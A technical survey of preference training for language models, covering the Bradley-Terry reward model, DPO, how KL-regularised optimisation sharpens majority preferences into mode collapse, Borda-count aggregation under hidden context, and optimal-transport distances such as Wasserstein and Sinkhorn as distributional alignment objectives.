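# Optimal Transport and Distributional Objectives for Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences

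## Background on preference training, distributions and optimal transport

In preference training, developers adjust a language model so that its answers fit human judgments better. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually fine-tuning on good example answers. In most of the judgments, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Standard methods turn each comparison into a separate term of a loss function, so they learn from one pair at a time.

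Other methods work on whole distributions. They might compare the scores of all the good answers in a batch with the scores of all the bad ones, or how often a model picks each option of a survey question with how often people pick it. Any such method needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and optimal transport supplies one. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, introduce it with an example from the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who wrote about the problem in 1781. A worker wants to shovel a pile of sand into a new shape with the least total effort. That minimum effort measures how different the two shapes are.

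### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), before proposing a shortcut. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations. Second, they sample pairs of answers from it, have human labellers compare them, and fit a reward model, a network that maps a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ to a single number $r(x,y)$. Third, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

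Getting from choices to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}, \qquad r_i = r(x,y_i)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training then picks the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

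$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ the answer that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data. This is the basic pairwise preference loss.

The preference model depends only on differences between rewards. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change any predicted preference, even if the constant differs between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work therefore shifted the rewards to average zero for each prompt. Without such a convention, a score of 4 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another are not measured from the same zero, which complicates any method that pools scores across prompts. The model also cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point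 out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences do contain such cycles.

### Reward with a penalty for drift

In the third phase the language model becomes a policy $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over answers: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

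Here $D$ supplies only the prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, defined below, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The positive number $\beta$ controls the strength of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer on which it was trained, and a policy optimized for reward alone tends to end up giving one high-scoring answer repeatedly.

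This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective reduces it, for each prompt, to $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy and a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

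An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its reward. For any two other answers, the ratio of their probabilities equals their ratio under the reference policy times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their rewards. A small $\beta$ turns a modest lead in reward into a large lead in probability, so this training can amplify a majority opinion.

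### Direct Preference Optimization

The exact solution is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers have usually approached the optimum by reinforcement learning instead, sampling answers from the policy as it trains. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss in the policy alone, with parameters $\theta$:

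$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the reward-model loss but replaces $r_\phi$ with $s_\theta$, an implicit reward computed from the two policies. Each training step raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly. In practice, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment and matched or beat it at summarisation and dialogue.

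*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model as implicit in its use of that model. Raheja and Pochhi add that this constraint holds only at the optimal solution and that nothing enforces it during training, which seems an important qualification. They see this as one reason DPO overfits more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty.

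### Four distributions

Methods that carry the label "distributional" differ first of all in what they treat as a distribution.

A reward model scores each pair of prompt and answer in a batch, which gives a distribution of reward scores across examples. The scores are real numbers, so they have an order and a distance between them. A method that uses this distribution might compare the scores of the winning answers with those of the losing ones.

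A distribution can also describe how different annotators judge the same answer to the same prompt. If a hundred people rate one answer from 1 to 5, their ratings form a distribution. If they instead choose between two answers and split 60–40, that split is also a distribution. A dataset with only one choice per pair doesn't directly record this spread.

The policy is itself a distribution over answers to a given prompt, and the KL penalty and the exact solution above both concern this distribution. One can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting how often each occurs. This works directly for a multiple-choice survey question, which has only a few possible answers. The answer to an open request could be any text, and hardly any text will appear twice, so one has to group the answers by meaning before counting them.

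Next-token probabilities lie one level further down. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and before each it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Distributions that are close at the token level can still express different opinions. A model may begin almost every answer with "I", whatever view it goes on to express, and a single later token such as "not" can reverse the meaning of the surrounding text.

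### Distances that go outcome by outcome

Let $p$ and $q$ be two distributions over the same $n$ outcomes, with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$. Three common measures compare them one outcome at a time.

Total variation adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Some texts, including *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025), omit the factor of 1/2 from the definition, so reported values can differ by a factor of two.

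The KL divergence averages log-ratios:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, and the value is infinite if $q$ gives zero to something that $p$ does not. The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids both troubles by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)}$$

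The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and papers do not always make clear which of the two they report. With natural logarithms, the distance is at most about 0.83.

Total variation, the KL divergence and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are all f-divergences, a family that Raheja and Pochhi give as a general replacement for the KL penalty. An f-divergence has the form $D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i q_i\, f(p_i/q_i)$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Each term depends only on the two probabilities of a single outcome, so relabelling the outcomes reorders the terms without changing the sum. An f-divergence therefore cannot account for "agree" being closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree".

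### The transport problem

Optimal transport brings that information in through a cost. Peyré and Cuturi illustrate the problem with warehouses and factories. Warehouse $i$ holds an amount $a_i$ of some material, factory $j$ needs an amount $b_j$, and a haulier charges $C_{ij}$ for each unit carried from $i$ to $j$. A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ gives the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$. The operator wants the cheapest one:

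$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

The constraints ensure that every warehouse ships everything it has and every factory gets exactly what it ordered. The row sums $a$ and column sums $b$ are the marginals of the plan, and $C$ is the cost matrix. For distributions, the material being moved is probability. In 1942, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed one source to split its probability among several destinations. This turned Monge's problem into a linear program, for which good algorithms exist.

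When the cost is a distance between outcomes, the minimum total cost is the Wasserstein distance $W_1(a,b)$. A variant uses the $p$-th power of the distance as the cost and takes the $p$-th root of the minimum, so for $p=2$ one long move adds more to the total than many short moves of the same combined length. If the cost is 1 between any two different outcomes, the minimum equals total variation. Only the cost specifies which outcomes are alike, so if it is poorly chosen, the resulting distance will be a poor measure of how much the distributions differ.

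### Transport on a line

Optimal transport is much easier when the outcomes are numbers, such as rewards or ratings. For two lists of $n$ numbers each, if the cost is a convex function of the difference, sorting both lists and pairing them in order gives an optimal plan. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) proves this with an exchange argument. If a lower number in one list is paired with a higher partner while a higher number is paired with a lower one, swapping the partners never raises the cost, and repeated swaps lead to the sorted pairing. For the scores 1, 2, 6 and the scores 2, 3, 4, the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, and $W_1$ is their average, 4/3. Both lists have a mean of 3, so comparing their means would show no difference.

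Lists of unequal length, or outcomes with unequal weights, call for a sweep instead. Start at the lowest outcome on each side, move as much probability as both allow, step forward on whichever side has run out, and continue. In general the plan pairs equal quantiles, and Peyré gives two equivalent formulas for the distance:

$$W_1(p,q) = \int_0^1 \big|F_p^{-1}(t) - F_q^{-1}(t)\big|\,dt = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big|F_p(s) - F_q(s)\big|\,ds$$

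The cumulative distribution $F_p(s)$ is the share of $p$ at or below $s$, and $F_p^{-1}(t)$ is the quantile at level $t$. Sorting the scores also lets us check whether every quantile of one distribution is at least as high as the same quantile of the other. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance, and some methods make it the training goal.

When neighbouring options on a scale are one step apart, the cumulative formula sums over the gaps between neighbours. If one distribution has more probability to the left of a gap than the other, the surplus must move one step to cross it, so that gap adds the size of the surplus to the sum.

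Suppose people answer a question with four ordered options in the proportions (0.54, 0.34, 0.08, 0.04). One model moves 0.2 of the probability from the first option to the second, and another moves 0.2 from the first to the fourth.

| | Answers | Total variation | KL divergence (people ‖ model) | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to the second option | (0.34, 0.54, 0.08, 0.04) | 0.2 | 0.093 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
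| Shift to the fourth option | (0.34, 0.34, 0.08, 0.24) | 0.2 | 0.178 | 0.23 | 0.6 |

The cumulative shares for people are 0.54, 0.88, 0.96 and 1. After the shift to the second option, they are 0.34, 0.88, 0.96 and 1. Only the first value differs from the human shares, so 0.2 crosses one gap between options, for a total of 0.2. After the shift to the fourth option, they are 0.34, 0.68, 0.76 and 1, so 0.2 crosses three gaps, for a total of 0.6. Total variation is 0.2 in both cases.

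The value in the KL column is also higher for the shift to the fourth option, but this is because few people chose that option, so an extra 0.2 there changes the ratios more. KL divergence doesn't depend on distance along the scale. Swapping the labels of the second and fourth options, for both people and the model, changes the human answers to (0.54, 0.04, 0.08, 0.34) and the model's to (0.34, 0.24, 0.08, 0.34). The KL divergence is still 0.178, while the Wasserstein distance falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

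The figure of 0.6 depends on the assumption that all steps are equally long. On a real questionnaire, the step across the midpoint, from mild agreement to mild disagreement, may well count for more than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and whoever writes the cost matrix has to decide how much each step counts. An option such as "don't know" has no obvious place on the line.

### The Sinkhorn algorithm

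Exact optimal transport is slow to compute in more than one dimension. Nguyen gives the running time for $n$ outcomes as order $n^3\log n$, compared with $n\log n$ for sorting, which solves the one-dimensional case. Estimating the transport distance also takes more samples in higher dimensions. In one dimension, halving the error takes about four times as many samples if the distributions have reasonably thin tails. In ten dimensions, the general bound implies about a thousand times as many.

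A common remedy for the computing time is to smooth the problem. Instead of the transport cost alone, one minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} + \varepsilon\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

under the same constraints. The added term is the negative of the plan's entropy, so a larger $\varepsilon$ favours plans that spread probability over many routes. *A Survey on Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2021) reports the result, due to the computer scientist Marco Cuturi, that makes this useful. The smoothed problem has a single solution, and it has the form $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$ with $K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$. Only the $n$ numbers $u_i$ and the $n$ numbers $v_j$ remain to be found. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with every $v_j = 1$ and alternates two updates:

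$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{a_i}{\sum_j K_{ij}v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{b_j}{\sum_i K_{ij}u_i}$$

Updating $u$ corrects the row sums but makes the column sums slightly wrong. Updating $v$ then corrects the column sums and leaves a smaller error in the row sums than before. Repeating these updates converges to a plan that has the correct row and column sums. Each step consists of multiplications and divisions, so it runs well on graphics processors, and a training program can pass gradients through it.

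A smoothed plan can have a higher transport cost than the exact one. For example, if people split 70–30 on a yes-or-no question and a model splits 50–50, with a cost of 1 for changing sides, the exact plan moves 0.2 from yes to no and nothing back. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the smoothed plan moves 0.212 from yes to no and 0.012 from no to yes, so its transport cost is 0.224 instead of 0.2. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the plan closer to the exact one but generally takes more iterations.

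### Three kinds of pluralism

The survey example treats a model as good when its answers are as varied as people's, but this is only one way to serve people who disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways in *Position*. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, a steerable one adopts a given perspective on request, and a distributionally pluralistic one gives each answer as often as a stated population does. They propose measuring distributional pluralism with the KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance. Distributional pluralism does not suit every question. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be able to describe but should not assert in half of its answers.

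## What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal, and what training does with them

When people disagree, a trained policy can misrepresent them for two reasons. The comparisons may lack the relevant information about how preferences are distributed in the population, in which case no training method can recover it. Or the comparisons may contain the information, but optimising the policy removes it from the distribution of the policy's answers, even though a different objective could have kept it.

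### Different populations, same comparisons

Suppose each person in a population ranks all the candidate answers to a prompt from best to worst. Their rankings form a distribution. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026), a paper on consensus rankings, uses the term "pairwise marginal" for the probability that a random person ranks one item above another. If each person judges only one pair, a dataset can at best reveal these marginals, however large it is.

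Three populations can rank answers A, B and C differently and still split 50–50 on every pair. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly because the second ranking reverses every comparison in the first, and B is nobody's first choice. In the second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so A is nobody's first choice. The third is spread evenly over all six possible rankings, and each answer is the favourite of one person in three.

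A distributionally pluralistic policy would give A, B and C in the proportions (1/2, 0, 1/2) for the first population, (0, 1/2, 1/2) for the second and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the third. The comparisons fit all three populations equally well, so they cannot determine which proportions to use. They cannot identify a compromise either, because everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second.

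With three or more answers, pairwise comparisons generally cannot determine how people's rankings are distributed, because the distribution has more free parameters than there are pairs to compare. A distribution over the six rankings of three answers has five free parameters, but there are only three pairs. With five answers, there are 119 free parameters and 10 pairs. The problem disappears only with two answers, since the share of people who prefer A to B is also the share whose favourite is A.

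### Strength of feeling, and indifference

Even with two answers, a comparison does not record how much better one is than the other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, its term for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and, when a dataset mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, the labelling criterion.

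They prove that comparisons alone cannot always show which answer has the higher average utility. In their example, everyone gives answer A a utility of 0. In one population, half the people give answer B a utility of 3 and the other half give it −1, so B averages 1. In a second population, the values are 1 and −3, so B averages −1. If people always choose the answer they prefer, both populations split 50–50 between A and B. Any algorithm that learns from the comparisons must give the same output for both populations, so it gets the order wrong for at least one.

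The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that noisy choices generally do not resolve the ambiguity, even though people make fewer mistakes when the gap in utility is large. The ambiguity remains unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its lead in utility, which it does not under the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if A leads by 0.405 for everyone, 60% of choices go to A. A also gets 60% of choices if it leads by 1.09 for four-fifths of people and trails by 5 for the rest, although its average lead is then −0.13.

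A 50–50 split is also ambiguous in a simpler way. Everyone may be indifferent and pick at random, or half the people may firmly want A and the other half B. If a given person chooses A with probability $q$, then one label from a random person is A with probability $\mu$, the average of $q$ over the population. In both cases $\mu$ is 1/2. Asking more people once each improves the estimate of $\mu$ but cannot distinguish the two cases.

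Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, and a single vote for A could come from a unanimous, indifferent or divided population. The reward model can estimate $\mu$ only by pooling labels from similar prompts, and even a perfect estimate would not distinguish indifference from disagreement.

A second judgment from the same person can separate them. If the two choices are independent apart from the person's own $q$, then

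$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = \mu^2 + (1-\mu)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The variance of $q$ measures how much people differ from each other. It is 0 in the indifferent population, where people repeat their choice half the time, and 1/4 in the divided one, where they always repeat it. Asking the same question twice is not ideal, because an annotator who remembers the first answer would spoil the test. Halpern and colleagues review less direct approaches. Under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of opinions in a population, and so are questions that ask for the best of three answers. How long someone takes to choose also carries information about the strength of their preference.

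### The fitted reward follows the Borda count

Faced with hidden context, a reward model still has to give each answer one number, so it combines people's preferences in some way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another candidate. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case where the reward model can assign any score to any answer and has unlimited data. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means

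$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is a random candidate, and comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie. The fitted model therefore reproduces each answer's average win rate. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to Zermelo, long before anyone applied it to language models.

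Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this ranking differs from the ranking by average utility. Answer A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The last column shows the rewards obtained by solving the equation above for this example, with C's reward set to zero.

| Answer | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward |
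|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

A has by far the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60–40. B still gets the highest reward, because it beats C by 90–10. The fitted rewards imply that only 46% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three splits, so the fitted model matches only the average win rates of A, B and C.

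An answer's Borda count can be interpreted as its average percentile. Each person's ranking gives the answer a position among all the candidates, and these positions are averaged over the population. The average ignores the size of the gaps between answers. For the 60% who love A, its 7-point lead over B counts no more than B's 1-point lead over C.

Whether that is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which badly hurts the few who need them. Averaging utilities would give those students more weight, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues point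 out that the Borda count ranks broadly acceptable answers above polarising ones, which critics say favours bland answers. The Borda and average-utility rankings sometimes agree, for example when hidden context adds independent noise with the same reasonably behaved distribution to every answer's utility.

The ranking also depends on which answers people compare. In the example, B comes first when the three answers are equally common among the candidates. If C made up less than a quarter of them, B would gain less from beating it and A would come first, though nobody's preferences had changed. This matters for language models because the candidates are usually samples from a model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-duplicates can change the learned rewards, and a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close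 neighbours. The remedy requires choosing a measure of distance between answers.

Some developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. In the example, A then comes first with two wins, but the labels no longer show whether it won by 60–40 or by 99–1.

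### How optimisation sharpens a majority

With only two answers, the comparisons do identify how many people favour each. Any further distortion must come from training. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $\Delta = r(y) - r(y')$ be the gap between their rewards. The reward-model loss for this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the minimum is at $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, where the model predicts exactly the observed split. For a 60–40 split, the gap $\Delta$ is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.405.

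In the policy step, substituting the fitted gap into the exact solution gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this result as $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. It holds for DPO as well as RLHF, since the two have the same optimum. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7 to 1. The majority's answer then gets 98.3% of the probability, compared with 60% when $\beta = 1$.

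| Split among people | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues say developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, even a 51–49 split leads to preference collapse, in which the policy almost always gives the majority's answer although a sizeable minority disagrees.

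The value $\beta = 1$ reproduces the split only because the Bradley-Terry model measures reward in units of log-odds. If a developer divided all the rewards by ten, $\beta = 0.1$ would have the same effect. An uneven reference policy also changes the result. If it already gives the majority's answer 90% of the time, the optimal policy for a 60–40 split at $\beta = 1$ gives that answer 93% of the time. If the reference policy gives it only 10% of the time, the optimal policy gives it 14% of the time, so most answers express the minority's view.

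Sharpening can also make a model worse at solving problems. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a policy that matches these proportions needs 2.5 attempts on average to try the right method. After sharpening with $\beta = 0.1$, it needs about 59.

### Collapse as the correct solution

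The formula holds for any reward, whether or not it comes from human preferences. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) study the optimum in this general case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse means that a policy concentrates on one answer, or one kind of answer, when several are good. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under common settings the objective's optimum is itself collapsed, so perfect optimisation would produce a collapsed policy even with good exploration and enough data.

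They trace this to two features of the objective. One is that reward gaps affect probabilities exponentially. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by 0.1 in reward, then with $\beta = 0.001$ the better one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues found that a weak penalty made the policy collapse onto the single highest-reward action, while a strong penalty preserved more of the good actions but left more probability on bad ones.

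The other feature appears when rewards are equal, as in mathematics problems where every correct answer scores 1. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference policy for any choice of $\beta$. If one correct method was rarer than another, it remains rarer by the same ratio.

When an answer has the higher reward but the lower reference probability, the two influences compete. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the value of $\beta$ at which they cancel:

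$$\beta = \frac{r(y) - r(y')}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y') - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

This threshold is about 0.18 for a 60–40 split and a reference policy that gives the majority's answer 10% of the time. The policy mostly gives the majority's answer below that value and the minority's above it. In one of their simulations, the formula predicted a switch at $\beta = 0.132$, and the preferred answer did change between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

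These results are consistent with *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse under a different definition. That proof shows that every answer the reference policy can give keeps a probability above zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues ask for all high-reward answers to have high probability. With a 60–40 split and $\beta = 0.01$, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about $2.5\times10^{-18}$, which satisfies the weaker condition, but in practice no user would ever see it.

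Researchers disagree about how much a different penalty would help preserve diversity. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Swapping its arguments gives the forward KL divergence, which is reputed to preserve more diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more than its direction. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, disagree for reasoning tasks with checkable answers and call the choice of divergence a neglected way to preserve diversity.

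The 60–40 example gives some support to both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward penalty the optimum is $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the minority's answer has a probability of 10.8%, compared with 1.7% under the usual penalty. At $\beta = 0.01$ it still has 1.2%, compared with practically nothing under the usual penalty. The forward penalty therefore sharpens far less, but it still turns a 40% minority into a small one. Like the usual penalty, it leaves the reference ratio unchanged when rewards are equal.

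All of these formulas assume that the policy can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that cannot, in a setting where each answer is either valid or invalid. The ideal target in this setting is the reference policy restricted to valid answers, which may be quite varied. If the model cannot represent that target, a small $\beta$ makes any gain in validity outweigh closeness to the reference policy. The paper's qualitative prediction is that training then tends towards narrow policies that reliably give a few valid answers.

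Experiments with language models fit this picture. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. They used RLHF on Llama-3.1, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and supervised fine-tuning on both models and Gemma-4. More training steps or a weaker penalty made the favoured side more dominant, including on topics not covered in training. Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the shift also appeared when models answered in their own words. Because the preference labels in most runs were unanimous, the experiments mainly test how far training pushes a favoured view, and are weaker evidence about what happens to a 60–40 split.

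### A defence of the pairwise loss

One could object that this account blames the pairwise loss too much. With repeated labels for a pair of answers, a Bradley-Terry model recovers the 60–40 split exactly, and only the policy step turns it into 98.3%. The proof by Slocum and colleagues works this way. A policy trained with DPO also retains the split in its probabilities. Its implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times \log 57.7$, or 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% preference. Someone who knows $\beta$ and the trained and reference policies could calculate the original split, but a user who sees only the answers could not.

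The KL penalty also allows a faithful policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a suitable reward can make the optimal policy match a chosen target with two separate peaks. To get a 60–40 split between two responses from a uniform reference with $\beta = 0.1$, their rewards should differ by 0.041, a tenth of the gap that the Bradley-Terry model fits. Some later methods change the objective to undo the sharpening in a similar way.

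This defence seems right for two answers with many labels, but it weakens as the data become more realistic. With a single label for a pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stops near 0.405 only if the model has learned from similar pairs that people disagree, or if something else limits the gap. If developers keep only the majority label for each pair, a 60–40 split looks unanimous even when many people labelled the pair.

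The earlier problems return when there are three or more answers. In the Borda example, the reward model predicts 46% for a pair that splits 60–40, so the error is present before the policy step. Slocum and colleagues extend their formula to many answers by replacing $p$ with the share of people who like an answer best, but they have to assume that a single set of rewards explains all the choices. This assumption fails when half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so all three rewards are equal. With a uniform reference policy, training then gives each answer one third of the probability at any value of $\beta$, although half the people like A best and the other half like C best.

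Sharpening is sometimes appropriate, because it can correct for rater error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this is thought to be random error. Giving extra weight to the majority then cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote would. Suppose raters split 60–40 and a policy gives the majority's answer 98.3% of the time. This is close to ideal if the 40% misread the question, but if they hold a considered view, the policy almost never expresses it. One label per person is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so choosing $\beta$ partly means guessing why people disagreed.

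## Comparing whole reward distributions by sorting

A pairwise loss penalises every pair that the policy ranks against the label, even when the annotator labelled it carelessly. One alternative is to ignore the pairing and compare all the chosen answers, as a group, with all the rejected ones. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) do this in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, with a method called Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT).

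AOT works with distributions of scores across training examples. An answer's score is

$$g_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

### Dominance in place of pairwise order

DPO pushes the policy towards $g_\theta(x,y_w) \ge g_\theta(x,y_l)$ in every pair. Melnyk and colleagues replace this condition with first-order stochastic dominance, which they define separately for unpaired and paired data.

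Unpaired data consist of prompts with a single answer each, marked good or bad. The condition is then

$$Q_{\mathrm{chosen}}(t) \ \ge\ Q_{\mathrm{rejected}}(t) \quad\text{for every } t\in[0,1]$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{chosen}}(t)$ is the quantile at level $t$ of the good answers' scores and $Q_{\mathrm{rejected}}(t)$ that of the bad answers' scores.

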